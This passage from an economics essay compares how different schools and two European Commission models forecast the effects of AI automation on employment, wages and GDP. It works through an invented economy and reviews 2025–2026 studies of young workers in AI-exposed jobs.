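| Output | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Wages | 60 | 60 | 48 |
| Profits, less the cost of the AI system | 40 | 36 | 48 |

The AI system and the output are the same in the last two columns, but wages differ by 12. If the 20 unemployed people then compete for jobs and push the wage down to 0.5, the difference grows to 20. A mistake about the technology would matter less here, since profits would be only 4 lower if the system cost 8 a year instead of 4.

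The wording of the law also affects how fast firms adopt AI. If the shorter week applies to everyone, firms without the AI system produce only 80 and keep 20 after paying wages. With the system they keep 36, so they have a strong reason to buy it. But if the shorter week applies only to firms that use AI, they compare 36 with the 40 they earn now and don't buy it. Cutting the week by a sixth instead of a fifth would avoid the problem, provided firms could sell the extra output. They would produce 104 instead of 100, enough to pay for the system and keep profits at 40.

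A neoclassical economist would object that the law reduces the return on capital from 28.6% to 22.5%, so owners may invest less or move their money abroad. Every firm in the example also has the same AI system, but a real restaurant where AI saves no labour would need a quarter more staff to cover the same hours, each at the old weekly pay. Eurofound's scenario for Europe, in which shorter hours saved about 12 million jobs, assumed a much smaller cut in hours, of 5%.

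Economists disagree about how much rules can change wages. The Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, argues that the answer depends on how much power employers have over pay. If they have a lot, laws and norms can explain much of the past rise in wage inequality, whereas if they have little, technology becomes the main explanation. The institute thinks employers' power is the bigger problem and that debates about AI distract from it.

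But technology also changes who has power. A strike costs a firm less if AI can do the strikers' work, and a union that could win a 32-hour week today may be too weak to defend it in ten years. Institutionalists who treat bargaining power as the cause and technology as the effect therefore also give an incomplete account.

### Can anyone score an institutionalist forecast?

Economists score a forecast by comparing it with what happened. Critics object that the older institutionalists give them nothing to compare, because the school has no standard model. Someone who explains everything by rules and power can also explain any result afterwards, for example by attributing job losses to employers' power or the survival of jobs to workers' power.

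Bush tried to make the theory more exact, but institutionalists still disagree about his version. The programme for the 2026 online conference of ICAPE, an association for pluralism in economics, includes a paper by Shiyan Xu on the defects of Bush's theory and how to refine it.

Institutionalists can reply that a forecast doesn't need a standard model if it states its conditions. One of them might predict that if a country cuts the working week by a fifth without cutting pay, there is a 70% chance that employment in firms that adopt AI will fall by less than 5% in three years. If the country passes the law, anyone can check the result. A common scoring method squares the gap between the probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The forecast scores 0.09 if the prediction comes true and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50%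 would score 0.25. If the country never passes the law, the forecast isn't scored.

Such scores have limits. A country may shorten the working week because it already has plenty of jobs, so a correct forecast doesn't prove that the law protected them. Comparing similar regions with and without the law would be a better test. Few countries make changes this large, so scores would accumulate slowly. Institutionalists would also have to make more precise forecasts. Supic and Josifidis's prediction that professionals' pay will stagnate is easy to compare with wage data, but it has no date or probability.

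To forecast employment, a government also needs the probability that the rules will change. If the shorter week has a 30% chance of becoming law in the invented economy, expected employment is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 80 = 86. Institutionalists can't yet estimate this probability with any confidence, but a forecaster from another school who holds today's rules fixed and predicts 80 implicitly assumes it is zero.

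## The same automation scenario in two models used by the European Commission

The table compares the four schools' results for the same AI system in the invented economy, measured in goods at the old prices. Every run now includes a cost of 4 a year for the system's wear, which the Marxian run earlier left out to keep the sums short.

| Run | Workers with jobs | Output, less the cost of the AI system | Wages | Profits, less the cost of the AI system |
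|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Neoclassical | 100 | 108 | 60 | 48 |
| Post Keynesian | 68 | 81 | 41 | 40 |
| Marxian, wages keep pace with productivity | 80 | 96 | 60 | 36 |
| Marxian, real wage stays the same | 80 | 96 | 48 | 48 |
| Institutionalist, shorter hours | 100 | 96 | 60 | 36 |
| Institutionalist, no bargaining power | 80 | 96 | 48 | 48 |

The Marxian and institutionalist runs give very similar results. If workers are too weak to win higher pay, the two match in every column. If workers share in the gains, total wages are 60 in both, and the only difference is whether 80 or 100 people earn them. But both runs assume that firms keep selling 100 units. The neoclassical and Post Keynesian runs calculate output instead, and it rises by 8 in the neoclassical run and falls by 19 in the Post Keynesian one.

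A project for the European Commission made the same comparison with two large models of the EU economy and also got results with opposite signs.

### Five automation scenarios

In 2019 the European Commission's energy department started a project on how energy use and the economy affect each other. Part of it dealt with four "megatrends", long-run changes that will happen alongside the move to clean energy: technological change, globalisation, demographic change and resource use.

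Kőműves (2020), in *Global megatrends and how they impact climate scenario modelling*, explains why an energy department has a reason to care about automation. Modellers measure the effect of a climate policy against a baseline, usually a projection in which present trends continue. If many people are going to lose their jobs to automation anyway, the public may fiercely resist a climate policy that disrupts a few more jobs.

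The project ran every scenario through both E3ME, the macroeconometric model behind the Eurofound study of European jobs, and GEM-E3-FiT, a CGE model that belongs to the firm E3-Modelling. Cambridge Econometrics, which runs E3ME, led the project.

In *Working towards a climate neutral Europe*, Barbieri, May-Gillings and colleagues (2020) report that the modellers built a middle-of-the-road case and four alternatives for each trend. The technology scenarios differ in how widely firms take up digital tools, how much productivity changes, how many jobs machines take over, and how governments respond. Cambridge Econometrics numbers these scenarios T1 to T5, which are probably the middle case and the four alternatives.

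In all five scenarios, the EU's GDP in 2050 is lower than the baseline in E3ME and higher in GEM-E3-FiT. Barbieri and colleagues published E3ME's preliminary figures for the EU and the United Kingdom two years before the Commission released the project's final reports in November 2022. The ranges run from the least to the most favourable scenario.

| E3ME results for 2050, compared with the baseline | GDP | Employment |
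|---|---|---|
| Technological change | −8.0% to −0.1% | −23.2% to −9.9% |
| Demographic change | −10.0% to +10.6% | −5.8% to +6.2% |
| Globalisation | −0.1% to +2.2% | 0.0% to +0.7% |
| Resource use | −0.3% to +0.6% | +0.1% |
| Low-carbon policies | +1.1% | +1.0% |

Technological change is the only trend that lowers GDP even in its most favourable scenario. Machines make workers more productive in E3ME too, but the economy is smaller because it employs so many fewer people. If the worst figures for GDP and employment come from the same scenario, output per worker there is 20% higher than in the baseline (0.920 ÷ 0.768 = 1.20). For the mildest figures, the gain is 11%.

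Cambridge Econometrics published GEM-E3-FiT's results as a chart, without the numbers. It reports that, across all the trends, the two models' results matched exactly in some scenarios, but in others had opposite signs and differed by more than 10%. If one of those wide gaps was in an automation scenario, GEM-E3-FiT must have put GDP at least 2% above the baseline, since E3ME's lowest figure was 8% below it.

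The firm that runs one of the two models made this comparison. Its article treats the other model fairly and says that nobody can tell in advance which gives the better picture of automation in the long run. However, Barbieri and colleagues, writing for policymakers and businesses, printed only E3ME's results "for the sake of clarity and simplicity". A footnote mentions the second model, but not that its result for automation had the opposite sign.

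### How the signs come apart

In both models, machines take over work and each remaining worker produces more. Lewney and colleagues drew a chart of what happens next in E3ME:

1. Households lose wages and spend less, which costs further jobs, as in the Post Keynesian run of the invented economy.
2. Costs per unit fall, because firms save more on wages than they pay for the machines. Part of the saving reaches customers as lower prices, which helps households and exporters.
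3. Firms that make machines and software get more orders, though some of those orders go abroad.

The lost wages reduce GDP, while cheaper goods and orders for machines raise it. In E3ME's megatrend runs, the lost wages weigh more.

In the 2019 Eurofound results, the final job losses were a little smaller than the direct ones in the EU as a whole and in most industries. The exception was shops, wholesalers, hotels and restaurants, which show the effect of lost wages most clearly. They gained little from the spending on machines, and their customers had less money, so they lost more jobs than machines had taken directly. When Lewney and colleagues added a shorter working week at full pay, the final losses in these industries fell below the direct ones.

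GEM-E3-FiT puts more weight on how much an economy can produce, which automation increases. Job losses still do some damage. According to Cambridge Econometrics, the modellers have added spare capacity in the labour market to what was once a pure CGE model, so some displaced workers don't find new jobs, whereas in the invented economy they all do. But the productivity gain outweighs this damage.

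E3ME has moved in the other direction. It now has equations for prices and a limit on how much each industry can produce. Both models therefore include the damage from lost wages and the gain from higher productivity, but they differ in the strength of each. Cambridge Econometrics concludes that readers can no longer tell from a label such as "CGE" how strong an effect is in a particular model.

A modeller can find out why the two forecasts differ by changing one assumption at a time. In the invented economy, output after paying for the AI system is 108 in the neoclassical run and 80.6 in the Post Keynesian run, a gap of 27.4. If competition makes the Post Keynesian firms cut their prices by a fifth, and owners and firms buy as many goods as before, output in that run rises to 106 and the gap shrinks to 2. Employment still differs, because only 88 people have jobs in that run, compared with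 100 in the neoclassical run.

Running the same test on the real models would show how much of the gap comes from the prices firms charge. Lewney and colleagues evidently think prices are important, because the first lesson they draw from their results is that Europe needs enough competition for customers to get the full benefit of higher productivity.

### The same model, with both signs

E3ME can give either lower or higher GDP when machines replace workers. In the Eurofound study, EU GDP in 2030 was 4.4% to 6.6% higher than in the baseline, even though 10% to 16% of jobs were lost. Economists who knew only that E3ME is Post Keynesian couldn't have predicted both results.

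Much of the gain comes from spending on machines, which Lewney and colleagues set in advance. In the high-cost case, this spending totalled €3.8 trillion between 2018 and 2030, at 2005 prices. The table subtracts the investment assumed for 2030 from the change in GDP.

| EU in 2030 | High cost | Low cost | Low cost, shorter hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in GDP | +6.6% | +4.4% | +5.9% |
| Assumed investment in automation, as a share of GDP | 7.3% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
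| Difference, in percentage points | −0.7 | −1.6 | −0.1 |
| Change in net domestic product | +2.9% | +1.4% | +3.7% |

In all three cases, GDP rises by less than firms spend on automation. Subtracting that spending from the GDP gain is a rough test, because firms import some of the machines and the people who build the rest spend their wages. But it suggests that without the added investment, E3ME would have shown lower GDP in 2019 as well. The last row of the table gives net domestic product, which leaves out spending that only replaces worn-out equipment. By 2030 firms were already replacing some of the new machines, so more than half of the gain disappears on this measure in the two cases without shorter hours.

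Other countries follow the same pattern. GDP rises most in China and India, where the assumed investment in the high-cost case reaches 15.5% of GDP in China and 18.3% in India in 2030. Lewney and colleagues doubt that investment on this scale is possible.

The different end dates may also matter. The Eurofound study ends in 2030, when firms are still installing machines, whereas the megatrend scenarios run to 2050. The same model, with the same technology, can forecast a boom for an early year and a slump for a later one. In the Post Keynesian run, for example, output was 115 in the year when firms paid for the AI system and 77 afterwards.

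E3ME's results for jobs are steadier than its results for GDP. Employment is 10% to 16% lower in the study for 2030 and 10% to 23% lower in the one for 2050. A government using E3ME could rely more on its projection of lower employment than on either of its GDP results.

### What counts as the same scenario

Inputs affect forecasts so much that a modeller can attribute the gap between two models to theory only if both use the same inputs, which is hard to arrange. Lewney and colleagues gave E3ME the number of jobs that would disappear. In a standard CGE model, employment is a result, so the modeller would enter a rise in productivity instead. In the invented economy, "20 workers fewer" and "25% more output per worker" describe the same machine. But entering a loss of jobs assumes that the workers have left their old employers, and the model then calculates whether anyone else hires them,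 whereas entering higher productivity leaves open how many people the firms will keep.

Investment is even harder to match. If two modellers each enter investment worth 7% of GDP, total spending rises in a Post Keynesian model, but in a textbook CGE model only the mix of spending changes.

The baselines have to match too. Suppose an automation scenario has machines doing 30% of today's work by 2050. If they already do 10% in one model's baseline and 25% in the other's, the scenario adds 20 percentage points of automation in the first model and only 5 in the second. Kőműves reports that different assumptions about the four megatrends move the EU's GDP in 2050 by up to about 10% in either direction, so a careless choice of baseline could make a large difference.

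In E3ME, the effect of climate policy hardly depends on the baseline. Barbieri and colleagues combined the worst scenarios for all four trends, which lowered GDP in 2050 by 17.1% and employment by 27.5%. Combining the best ones raised GDP by 12.5%, though automation still left employment 3.4% lower. GDP in the two baselines therefore differed by almost 30 points, but adding the same climate policies raised it by 0.9 percentage points in the worst case and 1.4 in the best, compared with 1.1% when they tested the policies alone. Barbieri and colleagues caution that the effect varied so little partly because they used one fixed set of policies throughout. A real government would probably change its climate policy if a quarter of all jobs disappeared.

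For automation, economists have learned more from checking the models' inputs than from checking their baselines. The amount of investment that Lewney and colleagues assumed was enough to turn a small fall in GDP into a substantial rise. Changing one assumption at a time would teach economists still more, because it could show whether prices, wages or investment is responsible for the gap between the two models' results. The published comparison identifies the effects that dominate in each model but doesn't measure them.

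### The same pair in climate policy

Trinomics' *Macroeconomics of energy and climate policies* describes an earlier two-year project, also led by Cambridge Econometrics, that used E3ME and GEM-E3, the family of models to which GEM-E3-FiT belongs. The partners chose models from two very different traditions to see how much assumptions about people's behaviour change the predicted effects of a policy. They also improved how the models treat new technology and the supply of money for investment.

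The supply of money matters for climate policy because governments want firms to build wind farms, power grids and better-insulated buildings. Suppose firms in the invented economy also build wind farms worth 5 a year after the AI system has arrived. In the neoclassical run, everybody already has a job, so the people who build the wind farms have to stop making something else, and output stays at 112. In the Post Keynesian run, spending by owners and firms rises from 44 to 49, which raises output from 84.6 to 94.2 and creates jobs for about 8 more people.

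Something similar happens in E3ME. When Barbieri and colleagues added climate policies to the combined scenarios, employment in 2050 rose by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points, because the policies replaced some of the jobs lost to automation. Policies can't have this effect in a model where automation causes no job losses. How a model treats automation therefore also affects its estimate of what climate policy will cost.

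Climate policy had a much smaller effect than automation in E3ME, about 1% of GDP compared with as much as 8%, so there was less room for the models' results to differ. Cambridge Econometrics observes that, across all the scenarios, the results depended more on the trend being modelled than on the choice of model. Automation was the scenario in which the choice of model determined whether the effect was positive or negative.

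### Do two results mark the limits of what could happen?

Cambridge Econometrics suggests that the results of the two models can be read as a range in which the true effect could fall. The idea is attractive because lost wages do a lot of harm in one model and little in the other. If the true harm is somewhere in between, and everything else in the models is right, the true effect on GDP should be in between as well.

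But both models can still be wrong, because they received the same automation scenarios. If the scenarios have machines taking over too little work, both results are off. The Commission published the reports in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, but the project ran from January 2019 to June 2021, according to Trinomics' *Study on the Macroeconomics of the Energy Union*. The modellers therefore had to guess the pace of automation before AI could write and program as it does now.

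The invented economy shows how much such a guess can matter. Suppose the AI system does the work of 40 people instead of 20 and costs 8 a year instead of 4.

| Output, less the cost of the AI system | Post Keynesian run | Neoclassical run |
|---|---|---|
| AI does the work of 20 people | 81 | 108 |
| AI does the work of 40 people | 67 | 116 |

Anyone who treated 81 to 108 as the full range of possible outcomes would have missed both results in the second row.

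E3ME's results for automation may also be too optimistic in some respects, although they are the gloomier of the two. Lewney and colleagues point out that their 2019 run assumes that all households spend the same share of any extra income. In fact, rich households spend a smaller share than poor ones, and automation moves income towards the owners of capital, who are mostly richer. The researchers therefore expect that consumer spending could fall further than their figures show. Their run also leaves out the difficulty that displaced workers have in moving to another region or learning another occupation. A model that included both effects might well give a lower result than E3ME's.

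Two schools can also miss a result that a third school would expect. In the invented economy, profits are 48 in the neoclassical run and 40 in the Post Keynesian run, but 36 if workers win a shorter week at full pay. Neither run includes a law about working hours, so the range from 40 to 48 leaves out what could happen if parliament passed one.

The Post Keynesian model doesn't always give lower output than the neoclassical one. With the government deficit of 21 that restores full employment, its output is 125 before paying for the AI system, compared with 112 in the neoclassical run. This is because all 100 workers use the AI system and make 1.25 units each, whereas the 20 displaced workers in the neoclassical run add only 0.6 each.

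## Whether spending keeps up when machines replace wages

Firms in the invented economy gain 8 a year from the AI system if their sales hold up. The neoclassical run requires owners and firms to spend all of that gain, and the Post Keynesian run assumes they spend none. If they spent it all, sales in the Post Keynesian run would stay at 100, and 80 people would have jobs instead of 68. Firms would then need to hire only the other 20, whose wages could buy what they make.

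Each compensation mechanism can fail if its conditions don't hold:

| Mechanism | How it replaces the lost spending | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower prices | Customers pay less and spend the difference | Firms that compete, and customers who want to buy more |
| New investment | Firms order machines and buildings | Firms that expect to sell what the machines make |
| New products | Firms hire people to make things that did not exist before | Work that people do better or more cheaply than AI, and buyers with money |
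| Owners' spending | Owners consume their higher profits | Owners who want to consume more |
| Lower interest rates | Firms and households borrow what others save | Room for rates to fall, and borrowers who respond |

These mechanisms are mostly different ways of spending the same 8. A firm can't both pass the whole saving on to its customers and pay it to its owners, so adding the mechanisms together would be a mistake. Investment that firms finance with new bank loans is the main exception.

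Lower prices protect jobs in an industry only if sales rise enough. If an industry needs a fifth less labour for each unit and cuts its price by a fifth, it has to sell 25% more to keep all its workers. Economists measure the response of sales by the price elasticity of demand, which is about 2 if a 1% price cut raises sales by 2%. With an elasticity of 2, the industry would employ 125 people for every 100 it had before. With an elasticity of 1 it would employ 100, and with 0.5 only 89. In the last case customers would spend less on the product than before, and total employment would hold up only if their spending elsewhere created 11 jobs to replace those lost.

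New products can make a large difference to wages. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the labour share settles at about 40% if no new tasks for people appear and at about 60% if new tasks balance automation. Output ends up slightly lower with more new tasks, because workers save less than owners and the economy builds fewer machines. A Post Keynesian would expect output to be higher, because workers spend more of their income than owners do.

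Some new mainstream models, such as the one in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), still assume full employment. But other economists have recently used mainstream methods to show how spending could fall short.

### A slump that a central bank can turn into a boom

*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) adds slow-changing wages and two groups of households to a version of Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model. Workers spend everything they earn. Owners, the richest 10%, enjoy holding wealth for its own sake, so they save a larger share of their income as they get richer.

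In their numerical example, AI raises capital's share of income from 40% to 43%. Suppose the central bank keeps the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) unchanged. Firms want more machines because machines can do more tasks, but fewer because they expect lower sales, and in this model the two effects cancel out. The owners' consumption doesn't change either. If output starts at 100, owners and firms still spend 40. That 40 now has to be 43% of output, so output falls to 40 ÷ 0.43, or about 93. Kalecki's equation gives the same result.

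Wages fall from 60 to 53, and Fornaro and Wolf's formulas imply that employment falls by about 13%. Firms automate to cut costs and sell more, but sales can fall even at the firms that automate.

If the central bank instead sets the interest rate that keeps everybody in work, the same technology causes a boom. Firms invest heavily at first, and output ends up about 10% higher. Workers then receive 57% of 110, or about 63, more than the 60 they started with.

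The central bank may find this hard to do. Early on, AI can reduce demand for labour by more than it raises productivity, in which case firms employ everyone only if real wages fall. Employers rarely cut money wages, so prices have to rise instead. The central bank could then face weak hiring and high inflation at the same time.

A few years later, once firms have built the machines, workers' lower share of income holds back consumption, so full employment requires a lower interest rate than before AI. Fornaro and Wolf assume that safe bonds pay 5 percentage points less than machines do, which puts the bond rate at about 0.5% initially. The rate soon reaches zero and can't fall further, so the economy stays below full employment. They apply this limit to the real rate, which makes the shortfall more likely than it would be in practice. With inflation at 2%, a central bank that cuts its rate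 to zero brings the real rate down to about −2%.

As a remedy, they study a wage subsidy funded by a tax on owners. It makes labour cheaper for firms, which holds down prices, and gives workers more to spend. In the example, a subsidy of 5% of the wage bill would bring workers' share of income back to 60% (0.57 ÷ 0.95). If everyone already has a job, the subsidy discourages investment, because workers consume more and the central bank has to raise interest rates.

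Fornaro and Wolf call their numbers highly speculative and do not predict a slump. Their result depends on the assumption that owners prefer holding wealth to spending it. If owners spent as much of any extra income as workers do, moving income from workers to owners would not reduce spending.

### Firms that take away each other's customers

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows why a firm would keep automating even if it could foresee the slump.

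Suppose the invented economy has ten firms with ten workers each. A firm that replaces a worker saves 0.4 a year, because the wage is 0.6 and AI does the job for 0.2. The worker used to spend the 0.6 evenly across all ten firms, so this firm loses only 0.06 in sales and is 0.34 better off. But if every firm replaces two workers, each saves 0.8 and loses 1.2 in sales, so each ends up 0.4 worse off. No firm gains by keeping its own workers, because it would still lose sales when the other nine dismiss theirs. A single firm that served the whole market would lose 0.6 in sales to save 0.4, so it would keep the worker.

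The example assumes that displaced workers earn nothing and that the money paid for AI leaves the industry. If new jobs or benefits replaced more than a third of the lost wages, automation would raise the firms' joint profits, and there would be no trap. In the full model, each further task costs more to automate, and firms automate somewhat too much unless displaced workers recover all their lost pay.

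Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated job, equal to the sales other firms lose as a result. In the example the tax would be 0.54, and firms would stop automating. They find that a basic income would not change firms' decisions to automate, because it raises every firm's sales whether or not the firm automates. A tax on profits would not change those decisions either, because it takes the same share of profit in both cases. Lower wages would remove the problem only if they fell almost to the cost of AI, and by then workers would have little to spend.

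The model covers one industry in one period. In its basic version, firms sell as many goods as before at lower prices, so people who keep their incomes can buy more. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that over-automation harms both workers and owners, but they leave out this gain because they add up wages and profits without adjusting for the lower prices.

They also consider the whole economy, where automation moves income to owners, who save more of it. They accept that the tax would be unnecessary if interest rates could fall freely, because others would then borrow and spend those savings. They consider the lost spending real if interest rates are already near zero, or if displaced workers can't borrow to get through the change. So their case for the tax depends partly on the same limit on interest rate cuts that the central bank faces in Fornaro and Wolf's model.

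*The Demand Externality of Automation* (Bayraktar, 2026) models firms' automation decisions in a whole economy where households differ in skill and wealth. In the model, automation increases output and consumption if many people own shares in firms and AI raises productivity strongly. If ownership is concentrated and AI mainly replaces poorer workers, who spend most of what they earn, firms may automate too much, even though skilled workers earn more. Bayraktar also examines a tax on automation and notes that it raises money only from automation that still takes place. The tax of 0.54 in the example above would raise nothing, so it could not pay for retraining.

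### Growth that runs out of buyers

Gries and Naudé (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, Jobs, Inequality and Productivity*, extend the argument to long-run growth. Most growth models assume Say's law, which holds that production creates enough income to buy everything produced and that people will spend it. Gries and Naudé drop this assumption and let only wage earners consume, not the owners of AI or financial assets. Growth in their model comes from new products, and fewer of them succeed when customers have less to spend.

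The effect of AI on wages depends on how easily it can replace labour, which economists measure as the elasticity of substitution. Suppose firms split their spending equally between workers and AI, and the amount of AI then doubles. If the elasticity is 2, workers' share falls to 41%. If it is 0.5, their share rises to 67%, because firms need people to work with the additional AI. In the first case, AI lets the economy produce more but limits what it can sell, and GDP may even shrink if the elasticity is very high.

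Gries and Naudé call for research on this elasticity and don't propose a specific policy, but in their model anything that gave wage earners part of the income from AI would help. Their assumption that owners never consume is extreme. They didn't expect mass unemployment soon, partly because they thought AI progress was slowing, but it has since sped up.

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas finds that AI would shrink an economy only if the labour share collapsed, owners had nearly everything they wanted, and interest rates could not fall far enough for investment to absorb the owners' savings. Governments would also have to do nothing about it.

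In his example, workers spend 90% of any extra income and owners spend 20%. Households also spend a basic 38 regardless of income. With a labour share of 60%, households spend an average of 62% of extra income, and output is 38 ÷ (1 − 0.62) = 100. AI then cuts the labour share to 5% and lowers prices by 30%. The lower prices raise basic spending only to 40, because people already have most of what they want. Households now spend an average of 23.5% of extra income, so output falls to 40 ÷ (1 − 0.235) ≈ 52.

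Imas doubts that this will happen, because AI will probably take over work gradually and people keep finding new things to want. The second reason matters more in his example. If basic spending rises only to 40, output falls once the labour share drops below 57%, so it can fall without a collapse in the labour share. But if people keep spending the same amount of money and buy more as prices fall, basic spending rises to 54, and output doesn't fall until the labour share is below 37%.

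This example leaves out investment. When Imas includes it, he finds that firms would have to invest more than half of output to keep output at 100 and avoid a slump, which he considers unrealistic. But in Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, which grows by 18% a year, investment reaches 56% of output simply as a result of household saving.

Imas suggests a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund that would pay dividends to all citizens. In his example, workers' income would have to rise from 5% to 57% of national income to keep output at 100, so the fund would have to pay them the difference, about half of national income.

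Imas also describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which AI shrinks the economy because people save too little. Young people save for retirement out of their wages, so when AI lowers wages, there is less money to build machines. In one simulation, national income rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below where it started. A government worried about this risk would give money to people who save, whereas one worried about weak spending would give it to people who spend. Imas thinks widely shared ownership of capital could address both problems.

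### Temporary or permanent

New Keynesians usually treat a shortfall in spending as temporary, while Post Keynesians think it can be permanent. But Fornaro and Wolf's trap also lasts indefinitely, so the length of a slump alone doesn't distinguish the schools.

In Fornaro and Wolf's model, a low enough interest rate would restore full employment, and a slump lasts only because the central bank can't set a rate that low. Post Keynesians think a slump can last even if the central bank can cut rates much further, because they doubt that cheaper loans or cheaper labour would make firms expand.

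A permanent loss can also look temporary. Economists often measure a slump by how far output is below what the economy could produce. But Fornaro and Wolf show that weak sales reduce investment, which lowers what the economy can produce. The gap can therefore shrink even if nobody spends more. Comparing output with what economists expected before AI spread avoids this problem, though those expectations may have been wrong.

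### What would tell them apart

The clearest evidence would come from a country where unemployment rose because of AI while interest rates were well above zero, since a slump with rates already at zero would fit both the New Keynesian and Post Keynesian explanations. If the central bank cut rates by several points and hiring recovered within a few years, the New Keynesian explanation would be better. If firms still didn't invest after rates fell and unemployment stayed high, the Post Keynesian one would be.

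Unemployment figures have to cover many years, because AI keeps improving. Suppose AI takes over 4 jobs a year in the invented economy and each displaced worker needs two years to find another. Unemployment then levels off at about 8 people. If no displaced worker finds another job, unemployment is also 8 after two years, but it reaches 20 after five. Economists could tell the two cases apart sooner by following the people who lost their jobs in a particular year.

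Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest watching for profits that fall during mass layoffs, since firms that cut costs should normally earn more. But in the Marxian run, the rate of profit could also fall once every firm had the AI system, because competition pushed prices down. The quantity of goods sold is a better guide to whether spending has fallen short. If it has, firms sell less even at lower prices, whereas if competition is the cause, prices fall and customers buy at least as much as before.

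To test whether spending recovers automatically when machines replace wages, economists could look for a country where AI spread quickly while the government and households were reducing their debts and neither exports nor investment was booming. If nearly everyone there still had a job after five or ten years, it would be hard to argue that nothing brings spending back automatically. Low unemployment alone would not settle the question, because borrowing, exports or investment could explain it.

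## What the data to 2026 can and cannot decide

No country offers that test yet. AI has spread quickly in the United States, but the country is in the middle of an investment boom. Economists have more direct evidence about the people whose work AI does best, especially the youngest.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. Their sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could do.

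Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Older workers show no comparable gap.

Many people still quote the 13% from the first version of the paper, in August 2025. That figure, and a later one of 16%, came from regressions that adjust for changes at each firm. The researchers now prefer the simple comparison, which gave 15% for July 2025. On that measure, the gap has widened by 4 percentage points in eleven months, to 19%. Comparing 13% with 19% would wrongly suggest a 6-point increase, because the two figures come from different methods.

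The gap arose because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, not because they dismissed them more often than others. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where they mostly use it as a helper.

Education is the weakest point in this evidence. Employment of young workers fell by 18 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, but by only 9 points after the researchers adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well leaves a gap of 8 points, which could be due to chance. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI is good at what universities teach, so adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's effect.

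Some of the divergence in young workers' employment began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger at ADP's clients than in national surveys. In their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add that the results adjusted for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the method of calculation. They don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, but they answer economists who blame higher interest rates by pointing out that it kept widening long after rates peaked.

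Other researchers disagree about how much of the weakness in youth employment is due to AI. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that the European Central Bank and the OECD attribute most of it to a cooling economy and a long-standing skills mismatch. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at US graduates in June, July and August 2026, when AI use at work might first have been widespread enough to matter. The graduates' unemployment rate did not rise significantly relative to earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who want a job but have stopped looking makes the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either.

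### Firms that use AI and firms that don't

If AI caused the decline, we would expect to see it mainly at firms that use AI. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) could check this in Denmark by linking a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of pay and hours. The survey covered eleven exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants and journalists.

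Two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbot users earned and worked about as much as similar people who didn't use chatbots. The data rule out average effects above 2%. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but the firms that encouraged chatbot use didn't cause the decline, since they hired as many young people as other firms did.

Their records end in December 2024, before AI could do much work on its own. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (Banque de France, October 2026), reports a similar pattern in France. Permanent hires of young people have fallen most in exposed occupations, but total employment at firms that use AI intensively doesn't differ significantly from employment at other firms.

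Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't can miss an effect that reaches every firm. Suppose one firm in the invented economy buys the AI system, cuts its prices and wins customers from a rival. The rival then hires fewer people although it uses no AI, while the first firm may hire more. Comparing the two would suggest that AI creates jobs.

Causation can also run the other way. Lee (2026), in *Position*, points out that a shortage of workers can lead firms to adopt AI.

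Job advertisements show a clearer fall. *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, a Dallas Fed analysis by Dodini and Smith, compares occupations within the same industries in Texas. By early 2025, firms posted about 8% fewer openings for an occupation if AI could automate 10 percentage points more of its tasks. Dodini and Smith estimate that this reduced all online job postings in Texas by 2.6% in 2025, too little to show up in the state's unemployment rate.

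Firms report small effects so far. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 2% of firms had cut jobs because of AI, though employment had declined more at firms that had built AI into their operations. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which nine in ten executives saw no effect on jobs or productivity over the past three years. For the next three, the executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and to cut employment by 0.7%.

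These expectations are relevant to the dispute about spending. With their current staff, the firms could make 1.4% more, but they expect to sell only a little over half of the extra output. A Post Keynesian would see a shortage of buyers here, while a neoclassical economist would expect other firms, including some that don't exist yet, to hire the workers these firms no longer need.

### Pay

Wages should help show whether firms want fewer workers. *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest* (Davis, 2026) reports that employment in the tenth of US sectors most exposed to AI fell by 1% after late 2022, while total employment grew by about 2.5%. Yet average weekly pay rose by 8.5% in the exposed sectors and 7.5% nationally. In computer systems design, employment fell by 5% and pay rose by 16.7%.

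Davis explains this by arguing that AI can replace textbook knowledge, which is most of what beginners have, but makes the judgement of experienced staff more valuable. Exposure to AI is associated with slower wage growth in occupations where experienced workers earn little more than beginners, and with faster wage growth in occupations where they earn far more.

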